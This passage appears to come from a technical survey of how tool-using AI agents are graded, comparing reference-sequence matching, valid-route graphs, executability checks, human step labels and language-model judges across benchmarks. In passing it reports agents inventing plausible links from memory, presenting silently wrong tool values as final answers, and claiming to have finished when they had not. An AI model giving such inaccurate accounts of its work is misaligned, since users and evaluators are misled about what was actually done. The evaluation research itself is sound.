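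Indirect wording lowered scores far more than dependence between calls did. Claude 4's exact match fell by 40 points when the wording became indirect, but it was less than three points lower on sequential tasks than on direct parallel ones. Inclusion fell by only 19 points on the indirect requests, so Claude often found most of the required tools but not the whole set. Longer references were also harder to match. Scores fell most steeply between three and five tools, although o4-mini and Kimi K2 also fell sharply beyond seven.

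He and colleagues then replaced the full list with 20 tools that a retriever chose by comparing the request with the tools' descriptions. When the retriever searched the whole catalogue, Claude 4's exact match on indirect requests was at most 0.015. The older Claude 3.7 did slightly better with two of the three retrievers, at 0.020 and 0.024. The retrievers found only 46% to 48% of the required tools.

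A plan can match only if the retriever finds every tool in the reference. If it has a 48% chance of finding each tool, independently of the others, it finds all of three tools 11% of the time and all of five tools 2.5% of the time. A score near zero was therefore almost inevitable, however capable the model. Claude 4 scored at most 0.033 even when the retriever searched only the request's own domain, but 0.445 when Claude 4 could read every tool in that domain, so the size of the catalogue was not the main cause of the low scores.

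The retriever had searched once, using the entire request as its query, although the request covered several unrelated needs. In another experiment, Claude 4 alternated between reasoning and acting. On indirect requests, it scored 0.031 with a single retrieval at the start and 0.472 with a new retrieval at each turn.

### Correct answers without a match

GPT-5 mini matched the reference on 15.5% of the indirect requests but answered 38.0% correctly. Even if every matching plan led to a correct answer, the model still answered 22.5% of the requests correctly without matching the reference, which is 59% of its correct answers. For Claude 4, the same calculation gives 7.2% of requests and 14% of correct answers.

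Some of these plans may have been valid alternatives. In one failure that the paper lists as typical, the request was for "a quick read on recent air pollution", and the model chose a tool for current pollution data where the reference used one for historical data. A user might well accept either. In another, the request involved airports in France, and the model chose a tool that returns all airports instead of one that filters by country. That choice is clumsier, but a user could still pick out the French airports from the result.

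Extra calls also break an exact match, but they don't necessarily make the answer wrong. He and colleagues describe a model that fetched every airport code in the world when the user wanted information about Zurich. This wastes time and money, but the user can still get the right information. The paper does not report precision, so readers can't tell how many of GPT-5 mini's misses were complete plans with extra calls.

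The model may also have known the answer and not needed the tools. It could define a common English word this way, but not report today's weather or a hotel's current price. Or the judge may have accepted wrong answers. He et al. regraded two other models with two smaller judges and got nearly the same averages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on indirect requests, the three judges' averages were 0.498, 0.482 and 0.486. But judges with the same average can disagree about individual answers, and they may all be too lenient in the same way.

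Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between exact match and answer accuracy, because the gap varies so much between models under the same judge. On indirect requests, Claude 3.7 had an exact match of 0.135, close to GPT-5 mini's 0.155, but an answer accuracy of only 0.246. Something GPT-5 mini did or knew probably helped it answer more requests correctly.

The paper contains one piece of evidence against valid alternatives as the main cause. A second judge rated how well each plan could solve the request, without relying on the reference. It gave GPT-5 mini's plans an average of 1.7 on what appears to be a ten-point scale. If more than a fifth of the requests had received a good plan that merely differed from the reference, the average should have been higher. For nearly every model, this judge's score is very close to ten times the exact match, which He and colleagues take as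 a sign that the judge can stand in for exact match. The closeness could equally mean that the judge is too harsh on incomplete or unusual plans. Settling this would require reading the plans that led to correct answers without matching the reference.

### Hiding the same tools behind a search function

A later study, *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), turned TRAJECT-Bench into a test of agents that search for tools and react to results. It used only the indirect parallel tasks. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, started with a search function and no other tools from the benchmark. Each search ranked the tools in the task's domain by keyword match, and the agent could call any tool it had found. The experimenters scored 720 runs in each condition.

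They split the matching grade into stages, which helps with the problem of telling a retrieval failure from a bad choice. Without any help from memory, the agent's results were:

- Its searches found 75.2% of the required tools.
- It called 68.0% of them.
- It made 66.0% of the reference calls with the right arguments.
- Half of its task-related calls (50.5%) matched a reference call.
- A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepted 68.1% of the final answers.

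The agent scored 66.0%, and most of the loss came at the search stage. Of the 34 points it lost, it lost about 25 because it never found the tool, seven because it found the tool but did not call it, and two because it never got the arguments right.

The environment pushed the agent towards the reference. A tool returned data only if the reference used it and the agent supplied the right required arguments. Any other call returned a general failure message with an instruction to reconsider the tool or arguments. An agent that chose a working alternative would therefore see it fail and keep trying until it found the reference tool. This raises recall and lowers precision compared with a live system, where the alternative would have worked the first time.

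In one task, a marketer wants to know whether three email addresses are disposable or usable. The reference uses three checkers from three providers: one checks email addresses, one checks for disposable addresses and one verifies an address. A single checker might well have been enough for all three addresses. The study lists as a limitation that TRAJECT-Bench supplies one reference where several sequences of tool calls may be plausible.

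This design also makes it easier to see the difference between matching the reference calls and giving an answer the judge accepts. The agent made 66.0% of the reference calls on average, so at most 66.0% of the runs can have made all of them. But the judge accepted 68.1% of the answers, even though it was told to reject incomplete ones. At least 2% of the runs therefore passed without making all the reference calls. Alternative tools can't explain this, because they returned no data. The most likely explanations are that the model used its own knowledge or that the judge was lenient.

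The study also shows why an agent's memory is a poor substitute for tool calls. A teacher wanted a fact about the number 42, a page of links on diversity and inclusion, and a definition of "excellent". The agent ran one broad search and found a dictionary, but no tools for the other two. It then answered from memory and invented plausible links. Comparing the run with the reference reveals the missing calls even when the answer looks complete.

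The study tested whether agents improve when they carry lessons from one task to the next. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed the runs and wrote short lessons, some from steps that worked and others from steps that failed. It kept at most ten of each kind.

| Lessons available | Required tools found | Reference calls made | Precision | Turns | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
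| From failures | 81.0% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, and lessons from successes made it waste fewer calls. An outcome grade would not have shown this difference, because answer accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of memory. The matching measures are useful here because the same agent is compared on the same tasks, so a flaw in a reference affects every condition.

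Some of the gains may still come from learning which of two equivalent tools TRAJECT-Bench's references usually contain. The model that wrote the lessons never saw the references, but it could infer this because it was shown which calls had failed and told to treat each failure as a wrong choice. In a smaller test, the experimenters gave the agent lessons from a user with mostly different domains and did not update them. Answer accuracy rose from 72% to 75%, so at least some of the lessons were general. The improvement in finding required tools did not carry over, as the share found barely changed (79.0% to 79.3%).

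### Arguments and order in MCPAgentBench

In *MCPAgentBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to eliminate alternative routes by editing the tasks. They collected more than 20,000 MCP tools, matched them with real user requests, and adjusted both by hand until each task had a single solution. The resulting benchmark has 178 tasks and 141 simulated tools. For each task, the agent sees the required tools mixed with distractors, for a total of 20 tools in the main experiment.

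A program compares the name and arguments of each call with the solution. Where several arguments would be acceptable, it compares only the name. This avoids failing an agent for wording a search query differently, but it also lets a call with useless arguments pass.

The Task Finish Score requires the agent's set of calls to be identical to the reference set, in any order. An extra call therefore fails the task. The Task Efficiency Finish Score also requires the same arrangement of calls, so that the agent makes independent calls at the same time and dependent ones in sequence. Both scores weight each task by the number of calls in its reference:

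score = Σ (passᵢ × nᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

Here passᵢ is 1 if the agent passes task i and 0 otherwise, and nᵢ is the number of calls in the reference. A task with two reference calls counts twice as much as a task with one.

The second score can drop sharply for reasons that have little to do with correctness. On everyday tasks with two independent calls, GPT-5 got 73.75 on the first score and 0 on the second because it always made one call at a time. OpenAI's o3 got 85 and 0 for the same reason. Users would have got the same results slightly later. Across all tasks, o3 ranked second of 11 models on the first score, but it scored 28.5 points lower on the second and dropped out of the top three.

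Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, made calls together whenever it could, so it lost nothing on the independent pairs. On everyday tasks where the second call was supposed to follow the first, its score fell from 86.25 to 51.25. This drop casts some doubt on the references, because Claude could not have filled in the correct arguments for both calls at once if the second had needed the result of the first. In about a third of these tasks, then, either the order was unnecessary or the program compared only names.

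Liu and colleagues present the second score as a measure of efficiency, but the measured time, which they also report, is more useful for choosing a fast agent. The second score doesn't help in choosing an accurate one.

### When matching is a fair test

Matching works well when the evaluator cares about the sequence itself. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, recommends its strictest mode for cases such as looking up a policy before authorising an action. The eligibility check in the refund procedure is one such case, because a run that skips it is wrong even if the refund turns out to be correct. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, the documentation for Google's agent development kit, adds another use for matching, regression tests, in which a developer checks whether an update has changed an agent's calls on familiar tasks. A mismatch in these tests is a reason to look at the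 run, but the developer can accept the new behaviour.

For other tasks, comparing a run with a reference sequence is fair only if the request determines which tools to use and what arguments to give them. Duplicate tools break the first condition, so TRAJECT-Bench removed many overlapping ones. Its direct requests come close to meeting both conditions, but its indirect requests often do not. A model's score of 0.445 on the indirect set therefore reflects both real mistakes and different readings of vague requests, in unknown proportions.

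Good runs can also differ from the reference in small ways. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents in simulated environments, gives the examples of an agent making independent read-only calls in a different order and choosing a different limit on the number of search results. Its training reward allows for such differences by combining a match with the reference, a check of the final database and a penalty for length. A valid alternative still loses some reward, but less than it would if the reward depended only on matching the reference.

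*CIPO* (2026), another training method, avoids exact matching because agents may use equivalent tools. Instead, it shows a judge the reference as one possible solution. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for mapping software, compares runs with the reference only to diagnose them, not to score them. Before comparing, it groups tools by function and discards read-only inspection calls. Discarding these calls suits map-making, where an extra look at the data is harmless, but in the refund procedure it would remove the eligibility check.

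*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often rigid program-based graders err. Three experts reviewed runs by MiniMax-M2.7 on 200 tasks from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares calls and the state of a simulator with stored solutions. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 tasks (20%). The causes included exact-match rules and "trajectory lock-in", where a grader accepts only a scripted route. In some cases the grader ended a run before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. The paper does not count the errors from each cause. In the 50 tasks Vaghasiya and colleagues examined most closely, 20 of the 25 official failures came from comparing states, so the 20% error rate is weak evidence about sequence matching alone.

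The longer a good run is, the more likely it is to differ from the reference. *PhGPO* (2026), a study of long-horizon tool planning, used successful reference sequences that averaged 6.4 calls for TRAJECT-Bench and 13.5 for Toolathlon. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake but has an independent 10% chance of taking a valid alternative at each step. It would match a six-call reference 53% of the time and a 13-call reference 25% of the time.

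## How can steps be graded when several routes are valid?

Sequence matching penalises valid alternatives because the grader compares the agent's calls with only one solution. A grader with a list of every solution could credit any call that belongs to one of them. An evaluator can produce that list only by building the tools and recording exactly what each one needs and returns.

### Listing every valid route

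*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) provides an environment of this kind for a fictional retailer, with 327 tasks and 1,665 tools. In one task, an accounting team has only the ID of a delivery attempt and wants to know which account paid for the purchase. No tool can look up the account directly from that ID, so the agent must find the shipment, then the order, and then work through the returns and payment records. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls, but runs average about 25 turns because the agent also has to search for its tools.

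Every piece of information in this world has one of 56 datatypes, such as shipment ID or refund status. A tool takes one to five datatypes as input and returns one. The agent sees only ordinary tool names and descriptions, but the grader can treat the tools as a graph. The agent's state is the set of datatypes it has obtained. A tool can run if all its inputs are in that set, and running it adds its output.

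A program lists the solutions by working backwards from the datatype the user wants. It finds each tool that returns this datatype, adds the tool's inputs to the list of things to obtain, and repeats until the information in the request covers everything on the list. This produces sets of tools that solve the task. The program discards any set that contains a smaller working set, then lists every order in which the tools in each remaining set can run.

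A small graph shows how this works. Suppose the agent knows an order number and must find the account that paid.

| Tool | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order | invoice |
| 2 | invoice | payment |
| 3 | order | return request |
| 4 | return request | refund |
| 5 | refund | payment |
| 6 | payment | account |
| 7 | order | delivery status |

Only tool 6 returns an account, and it needs a payment, which either tool 2 or tool 5 can return. Tool 2 needs an invoice, which tool 1 can get from the order. Tool 5 needs a refund, and getting one requires both tool 3 and tool 4. This gives two routes, 1-2-6 and 3-4-5-6, and tool 7 is on neither. Both routes count because neither contains all the tools of the other.

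Liu and colleagues define a progress call as one that yields a new value that at least one valid route needs. Suppose the agent calls tools 3, 7, 1, 2 and 6:

| Call | New value | Progress call? | Fewest calls still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 3 |
| Tool 3 | return request | yes | 3 |
| Tool 7 | delivery status | no | 3 |
| Tool 1 | invoice | yes | 2 |
| Tool 2 | payment | yes | 1 |
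| Tool 6 | account | yes | 0 |

Four of the five calls count as progress, whereas a comparison with the shorter route alone would credit three. But the call to tool 3 earns credit without bringing the agent closer to the account. An agent could earn credit by starting several routes and finishing none. The last column would show this, and a program could compute it from the same graph, but the benchmark does not include it as a metric.

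A route also includes only the information that later calls need. In the refund procedure, `issue_refund` does not take the result of `check_eligibility` as an input, so the program would drop the check from every route. The check would then count as a wasted call, and a run that skipped it would count as perfect. An evaluator who wants to require the check has to add its result to the list of things a run must obtain.

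### Scores on PlanBench-XL

PlanBench-XL uses progress calls to diagnose failures, not to score runs. Its accuracy figure requires the right answer, and also requires that the agent obtained the target datatype from a successful call. The other main metrics are:

- Precision is the share of the datatypes the agent obtained that lie on any valid route. In the example it is 4/5, or 80%.
- Explored datatypes are the new datatypes that came within the agent's reach through the tools it retrieved.
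- The search-to-call ratio is the number of searches divided by the number of tool calls.
- The invalid call rate is the share of calls that break the rules, for example by using a tool the agent has not retrieved or an input it has not obtained.

These are the June 2026 results for six of the ten models, without blocking:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Turns | Explored datatypes | Searches per call | Invalid calls |
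|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% | 91.47% | 19.6 | 27.4 | 1.59 | 0.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 65.57% | 31.4 | 25.3 | 2.80 | 8.27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% | 85.29% | 57.9 | 25.2 | 10.44 | 2.94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 72.92% | 22.9 | 20.7 | 2.70 | 6.28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.96% | 59.67% | 19.1 | 19.2 | 2.22 | 21.47% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.07% | 71.25% | 10.8 | 9.2 | 1.97 | 51.71% |

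Precision is a poor substitute for accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini had about the same precision as GPT-5.4 but solved almost no tasks. More than half of its calls were invalid, and invalid calls don't lower precision because they return no datatype. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had lower precision than GPT-5.4 but solved more tasks. Accuracy correlates much more closely with the number of datatypes explored (0.90 across the ten models). Some of the causation probably runs from accuracy to exploration, since every successful call gives an agent more to search from.

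A run that gives the correct answer can still fail if it doesn't reach the target datatype. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to find the ID of the payment method for a purchase. It gave the expected answer, `pm_9001`, but it had looked up the default method on the draft order instead of the method on the payment. Failing this run is defensible because the two methods could have differed.

A GPT-5.4 run is harder to dismiss. The agent had obtained `pm_9001` in the same roundabout way and passed it to a tool that looks up a payment method's type. The environment rejected the call because the ID had the wrong datatype, although it was the right string for the right tool. The agent tried again, made another call of the same kind, and reached the error limit. A real database would probably have returned "credit card", the expected answer. The list of "all valid routes" is therefore complete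 only under the designers' rules about which records can substitute for others.

### Blocked routes and silent failures

Only 185 of the catalogue's 1,665 tools do useful work. Another 925 are noisy variants of these, five for each, and are described as outdated or otherwise unreliable. The remaining 555 match the number of replacement tools that the blocking tests require, which is three for each working tool.

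Blocking tests whether an agent can change its plan. Before a run, a program picks some tools that lie on valid routes. When a search would return one of them, the agent gets replacements instead:

- An explicit failure returns an error message when the agent calls it.
- A silent failure returns a wrong value with no error, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- A misleading tool does something related but different, such as returning the order's status, and its description is accurate.

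Replacement tools that fail, explicitly or silently, have nearly the same names and descriptions as the originals, so the agent can discover the fault only by calling them. At least one valid route always stays open. In the small graph, blocking tool 2 would close the shorter route, and an agent that already held the invoice would have to go back to the order and start again with the return request.

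GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to about 30% when blocking left roughly one route open, and to 11.36% in the most severe test, where only the longest route remained. The prompt included a statement that a solution existed.

Liu and colleagues kept the same tools blocked, changed only how the replacements behaved, and found that all four models scored lowest when the failures were silent. After a silent failure, the agents passed the wrong value into a later call 42.2% of the time, with rates of 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. They never did this with an error message. Misleading tools caused little trouble because they made up at most 3% of the replacements that any model called.

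A wrong value can lead an agent to continue along a route that an error message would have shown to be closed. Some of the wrong values were obvious. In one run, GPT-5.4 got an error from the tool that looks up account numbers, tried a variant of that tool, received "aaabbbundefined", and gave this as its final answer.

In a further test, the harness flagged each wrong answer and prompted the agent to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models still gained less than five percentage points.

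### Where failed runs went wrong

Progress calls show when a failed run left the valid routes. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made at least one progress call, then made a call that was on no valid route and never made progress again. Across the four models analysed, only 3.0% of failures were runs in which the agent returned to a valid route but still did not finish.

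In failed runs without blocking, the agent had already retrieved a tool that could have advanced the task before 78.0% of its off-route calls. With blocking, the figure was 71.1%. The tool retriever was therefore usually not the cause of these calls. Because the percentages count calls, a run with 20 off-route calls counts 20 times as much as a run with one, and the figures don't show how many failed runs better choices would have rescued. The retriever was also unusually dependable, because once it had interpreted a request correctly, it returned every working tool that matched. With a real catalogue, search might cause more of the off-route calls.

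Agents tended to use whatever they had found most recently. Recently retrieved tools accounted for 74.1% of the off-route calls in unblocked runs. When a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two rounds of retrieval earlier in 44.7% of cases.

The models also ended their failed runs differently. Excluding formatting errors, GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures and said it could not determine the answer, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 90.8% of its failures. The two have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-5.4 at least tells the user it has failed, and does so in fewer than half as many turns on average. Llama 3.3 70B is the riskiest of the three for users because 81.7% of its failures ended with a wrong value presented as the answer.

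### How long a run stays executable

This method depends on a synthetic world in which every tool has declared inputs and outputs and every lookup has one correct result. As Liu and colleagues point out, evaluators can move it to other domains by replacing the datatypes, tools and database, but that means building another synthetic world. Checking only whether each call could run when the agent made it requires much less information.

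Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, published such a method in October 2026. A prefix is the first k calls of a run, and it is executable if every call in it works. The grader uses no language model and no reference trajectory:

1. It starts from the environment's initial state and replays the agent's calls in order.
2. For each call, it checks that the tool is available, that the arguments fit the schema, that any values the call refers to exist and are current, and that the tool's preconditions hold.
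3. If the environment accepts the call, the grader updates the state and moves to the next call.
4. At the first failure, it records the position and stops. It keeps the outcome of the full run separately.

Let T be the number of calls and F the position of the first failed call, with F = T + 1 if none fails. The main measures are then:

- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs with F = T + 1.
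- The prefix score is (F − 1)/T, averaged over runs. A run of four calls that first fails at the third scores 2/4 = 0.5.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs with a failed call that still succeed.

Suppose an agent must delete a contact and has only a phone number. It first passes the phone number as the contact's ID, and the environment rejects the call. It then searches for the contact, gets the real ID and deletes the right record. The task succeeds, but F = 1 and the prefix score is 0. An agent that searches first and then deletes scores 1.

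On 200 multi-turn tasks from version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), four agents running on GPT-5.4 gave these results:

| Agent | Final success | Fully executable runs | Success after a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with no plan | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0 of 61 runs |
| Writes a plan but need not follow it | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 of 44 runs |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 0.94 | 0.47 | 88% of 106 runs |
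| Follows a plan that a model has checked | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 of 12 runs |

The two agents that follow a plan tie on final success, but about half of the successes by the agent with an unchecked plan came after a failed call. With Llama 4 Maverick, 138 of that agent's 148 successes did. If a failed call has no consequences, a user might not care. If calls trigger outside transactions or require a person to step in, the checked plan is the better choice.

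This advantage did not carry over to the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench. There, all four GPT-5.4 agents produced fully executable runs 93% to 95% of the time but succeeded on only 43% to 51% of tasks. The ReAct agent failed about 93 of the 164 tasks, and in all but seven of those failures, every call ran. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that executability does not establish correctness. The refund shortcut would get a perfect prefix score because every call in it runs.

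### Scoring effects on real servers

Real servers rarely come with a list of datatypes or preconditions. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, July 2026) instead starts from a successful run. An agent pursues a goal on live MCP servers, and a language model then reduces the successful run to the effects that any solution should produce. The released study has 750 tasks on 121 servers.

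One request asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google, including a year of share prices. The original agent fetched the prices with a tool named `download`. The checkpoint for this step accepts either `download` or `get_price_history`, as long as the period is one year. A run passes if it meets four conditions:

- For each required tool effect, it includes a call to one of the listed tools with suitable arguments.
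- Each required value appears in the results.
- It has no forbidden effect, such as deleting a record.
- Where one effect depends on another, they occur in the right order.

A language model can judge equivalence by reviewing failed tool effects and passing those that the agent achieved with an unlisted tool. This review is optional, and Kamiński and colleagues switched it off for every score they report. In a separate test, four judges each reviewed the same 4,500 failed checkpoints and overturned between 4.9% and 5.7% of them.

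Agents have less freedom to choose a route than this design suggests. Only 15.5% of the tool checkpoints list more than one acceptable tool. The framework also replays recorded results instead of contacting the servers, so that every model faces the same conditions. An agent that makes a call unlike any in the recording gets an error, so a new route fails even if it would have worked on the live server. Replay also limits what the test of the judges can show, because the judges were looking for successful calls with an equivalent effect, and replay prevents many such calls from succeeding.

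Live servers are a poor alternative for scoring because their data changes too quickly. When the researchers repeated 246 recorded runs, only 33% of the calls that completed returned the same result as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different.

Qwen3.7-Max did best, with a pass^3 of 51.2%. For 31% of the tasks, no model succeeded in all three attempts. Averaged over 24 models, the rate fell from 39% for chains of one or two tools to 13% for chains of five or more.

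These rates are probably too low. Annotators reviewed the results of one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and recorded 975 verdicts:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer fails | 230 | 231 |

People agreed with 95% of the scorer's passes but only half of its fails. The scorer passed 68% of the results that people accepted, and its overall agreement with them was 73.7%. The paper's abstract cites an agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable, but that figure measures how consistently the annotators rated the scorer, not how often the scorer was right. The check covers a single model, so it cannot show whether the scorer's strictness hurts some models more than others.

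The value checks may account for some of the wrongly failed runs. The paper says that the scoring never grades the final answer, but in the share-price example, one checkpoint requires the final message to contain certain words, including "fundamentals" and "balance sheet". An agent that fetched everything and described it in other words would fail. Value checks make up 49% of unmet checkpoints, and the equivalence judge cannot overturn them because it reviews only tool effects.

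Some tasks are also faulty. On 104 of the 750, even the original run does not produce all the required effects. Removing those tasks raises every model's score by about six points and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Labels from people

A grader that credits only new values will count a search that finds nothing as waste, even if the search was sensible. PlanBench-XL partly avoids this by excluding searches for tools from its progress calls, but it still counts an exploratory tool call as off-route, whereas human graders can make finer distinctions.

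Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. Each step gets one of three labels:

- +1 if it is correct and advances the task, which includes correcting an earlier mistake
- 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be dead
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes breaking a policy or repeating a failed action without changing anything

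In the refund example, a harmless second lookup of the order would probably get 0. Issuing a refund without the eligibility check breaks the procedure and gets −1.

A further rule also gives −1 to every later step that depends on a wrong one, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. For example, if an agent opens the wrong customer's record and then successfully looks up that customer's order, the lookup also gets −1.

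Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. This is good for such a fine-grained task, but the annotators could see official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. The models' labels matched the final human ones only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators did not simply copy them.

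The labels also show how much credit a failed run can earn:

| Source of the tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Correct steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| BFCL (multi-turn tool calls) | 64.3% | 91.8% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 47.3% | 89.3% |

Even with the rule about later steps, nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed BFCL runs were correct. Stopping early makes the problem worse, because an agent that makes two sensible searches and gives up would have a perfect average. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it quit difficult tasks before making many mistakes.

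Average step scores should therefore not be used to decide which agent is better at finishing tasks. They are more useful alongside the outcome. Fan and colleagues found that combining step scores with outcome scores worked better than outcome scores alone for picking the best of several runs.

### Models trained to score steps

Human labels are too slow to guide an agent while it works. A process reward model is a language model that scores individual steps, often so that an agent can compare possible actions before taking one. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests these models on 984 cases. Each case gives the run so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the model must pick the correct action.

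The researchers obtained the wrong actions in two ways. For some, they followed a reference trajectory up to a certain step, asked a model for the next call, and used that call as the wrong action if it differed in substance from the reference. For others, they let an agent run freely, kept the runs that failed, and had a language model find the first mistake in each and write a correction.

Labelling steps against a reference can mark a valid alternative as wrong. To guard against this, three language models judged whether the action labelled correct was strictly better than the alternative. The researchers kept a case if all three judged that it was and discarded it if none did, and people checked some of the split votes. In a sample of 100 verified cases, people agreed with the labels 96% of the time. But this filter also removes cases in which both actions are good, so the benchmark can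 test whether a scorer recognises a worse action but not whether it accepts two valid routes.

Even so, many open-weight models, along with scorers trained on mathematics or web browsing, struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Scorers that Li and colleagues trained on tool calls did much better, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the best of them beat the commercial models.

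Two scorers trained on labelled examples lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their performance on unfamiliar data, while one trained by reinforcement learning still improved. An evaluator who adds new tools to a catalogue should therefore retest a step scorer on labelled steps that use those tools.

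## How reliable are language models as judges of trajectories?

Programs can grade steps only where someone has declared what each tool needs and returns, and people take hours to label a long run. An evaluator can instead give the log to a general-purpose language model and ask whether the agent did well. Such a judge needs no special training, but it makes mistakes, and their number and kind depend heavily on how the evaluator sets it up.

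### Building a judge

The evaluator first decides how much the judge reads, from the final reply alone (as in MCP-Atlas) to every thought, call and result. The evaluator can ask the judge whether the agent met the request, or tell it to check each step. The evaluator may also supply a reference, such as a list of requirements, and may ask for one verdict or several scores. Some judges grade each run on its own, while others pick the better of two.

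Two benchmarks that run on real MCP servers differ on most of these choices. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen et al., 2025) has 95 everyday tasks and a catalogue of 527 tools. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2025) has 104 tasks and 250 tools.

| | LiveMCPBench | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | DeepSeek-V3 | o4-mini |
| What it reads | the task, the trajectory (including searches for tools) and the tool descriptions | the request, the final answer, a summary of the trajectory, the number of rounds and the list of tools |
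| Reference | key points that a successful run must satisfy | a precise version of the request and an analysis of which calls depend on which |
| Verdict | success or failure | six scores from 1 to 10 |
| Judgments per run | one | five, averaged |

One task in LiveMCPBench is to summarise the day's news and save the summary as a PDF. Its key points might be fetching today's news and saving the file. The agent can use any tools to do this, so it isn't penalised for taking an unusual route.

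MCP-Bench's six scores cover how fully the agent did the task, whether tool results support its claims, its choice of tools, the arguments it gives them, its handling of dependencies between calls, and its efficiency. Language models can give different scores when the criteria appear in a different order, so Wang and colleagues shuffle the criteria for each of five judgments and average the scores. They report that averaging makes the scores less variable, though it cannot remove an error that all five judgments share.

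Programs separately check that each tool exists, that its arguments fit the schema and that the call runs. The published overall scores fit an average that gives equal weight to four parts, namely the program checks as a group and the three judged areas (completion, tool use and planning). Including the program checks makes weak agents look better than their judged scores suggest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.428 overall in 2025, but its six judged scores average 0.263, and more than half of its total came from the program checks. GPT-5 scored 0.749 overall and averaged 0.668 on the judged scores.

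MCP-Bench used o4-mini to write its tasks and analyse their dependencies, and o4-mini then uses that analysis when it judges the runs. People inspected the tasks and the analysis, but an agent may still lose marks for following a different plan from o4-mini's. The judge also reads only a summary of the run, so it can miss a fault that the summary leaves out.

### Agreement with people in LiveMCPBench

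Mo and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and found 78.95% agreement. The paper also gives the judge's pass rates and its F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Together these figures imply the following counts for the 190 runs:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 116 | 14 |
| People fail | 26 | 34 |

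The judge's sensitivity is therefore 89%, but its specificity is only 57%, because it passed 26 of the 60 runs that people failed. Its 79% agreement with people is only 11 points higher than the 68% it would have achieved by passing every run without reading it.

Mo and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause. In 18 cases (45%), the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished or that it had information it could not get, and the judge accepted this assumption. Another 30% were about whether an answer was complete or only partial. Most of the rest were about how much detail to require.

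They also tried a vote among ten models on the Sonnet 4 runs. The vote agreed with people 77.89% of the time, compared with 81.05% for the best single judge, DeepSeek-V3, and 58.95% for the weakest, DeepSeek-R1. A vote is thus a reasonable choice for an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is good. The paper also gives an upper limit of 97.89%, the share of runs on which at least one of the ten models agreed with people. That limit means little with only two possible verdicts, since two judges that always disagreed with each other would reach 100%.

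### Planting faults in correct runs

Mohammadi plants the faults himself, so he can test judges without human labels. He uses the refund desk from the first section. A script carries out the six-step procedure correctly, and a second program changes one thing and reruns the edited calls, so every tool result is genuine. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

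The main comparison uses Qwen2.5 14B, a model small enough to run on a workstation, as two judges. The reply judge reads only the request and the final reply, and decides whether the reply resolves the request. Its prompt includes a warning that unseen steps are not evidence of failure. The step judge reads the whole run and must check each step against the written procedure. Both judges flag faults, so their results are given here as recall and false alarms.

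The reply judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs but also 33% of the clean ones. The step judge flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

The reply judge's 61% recall greatly overstates what it detected. The two runs that refund €120 have identical replies, although only one checks eligibility first. If the judge flags both, its flag on the run that skipped the check still counts toward recall, even though it flagged the same reply in the clean run. This happened often, since the judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds.

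Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags:

Δ = (1/n) Σ [J(faulty runᵢ) − J(clean originalᵢ)]

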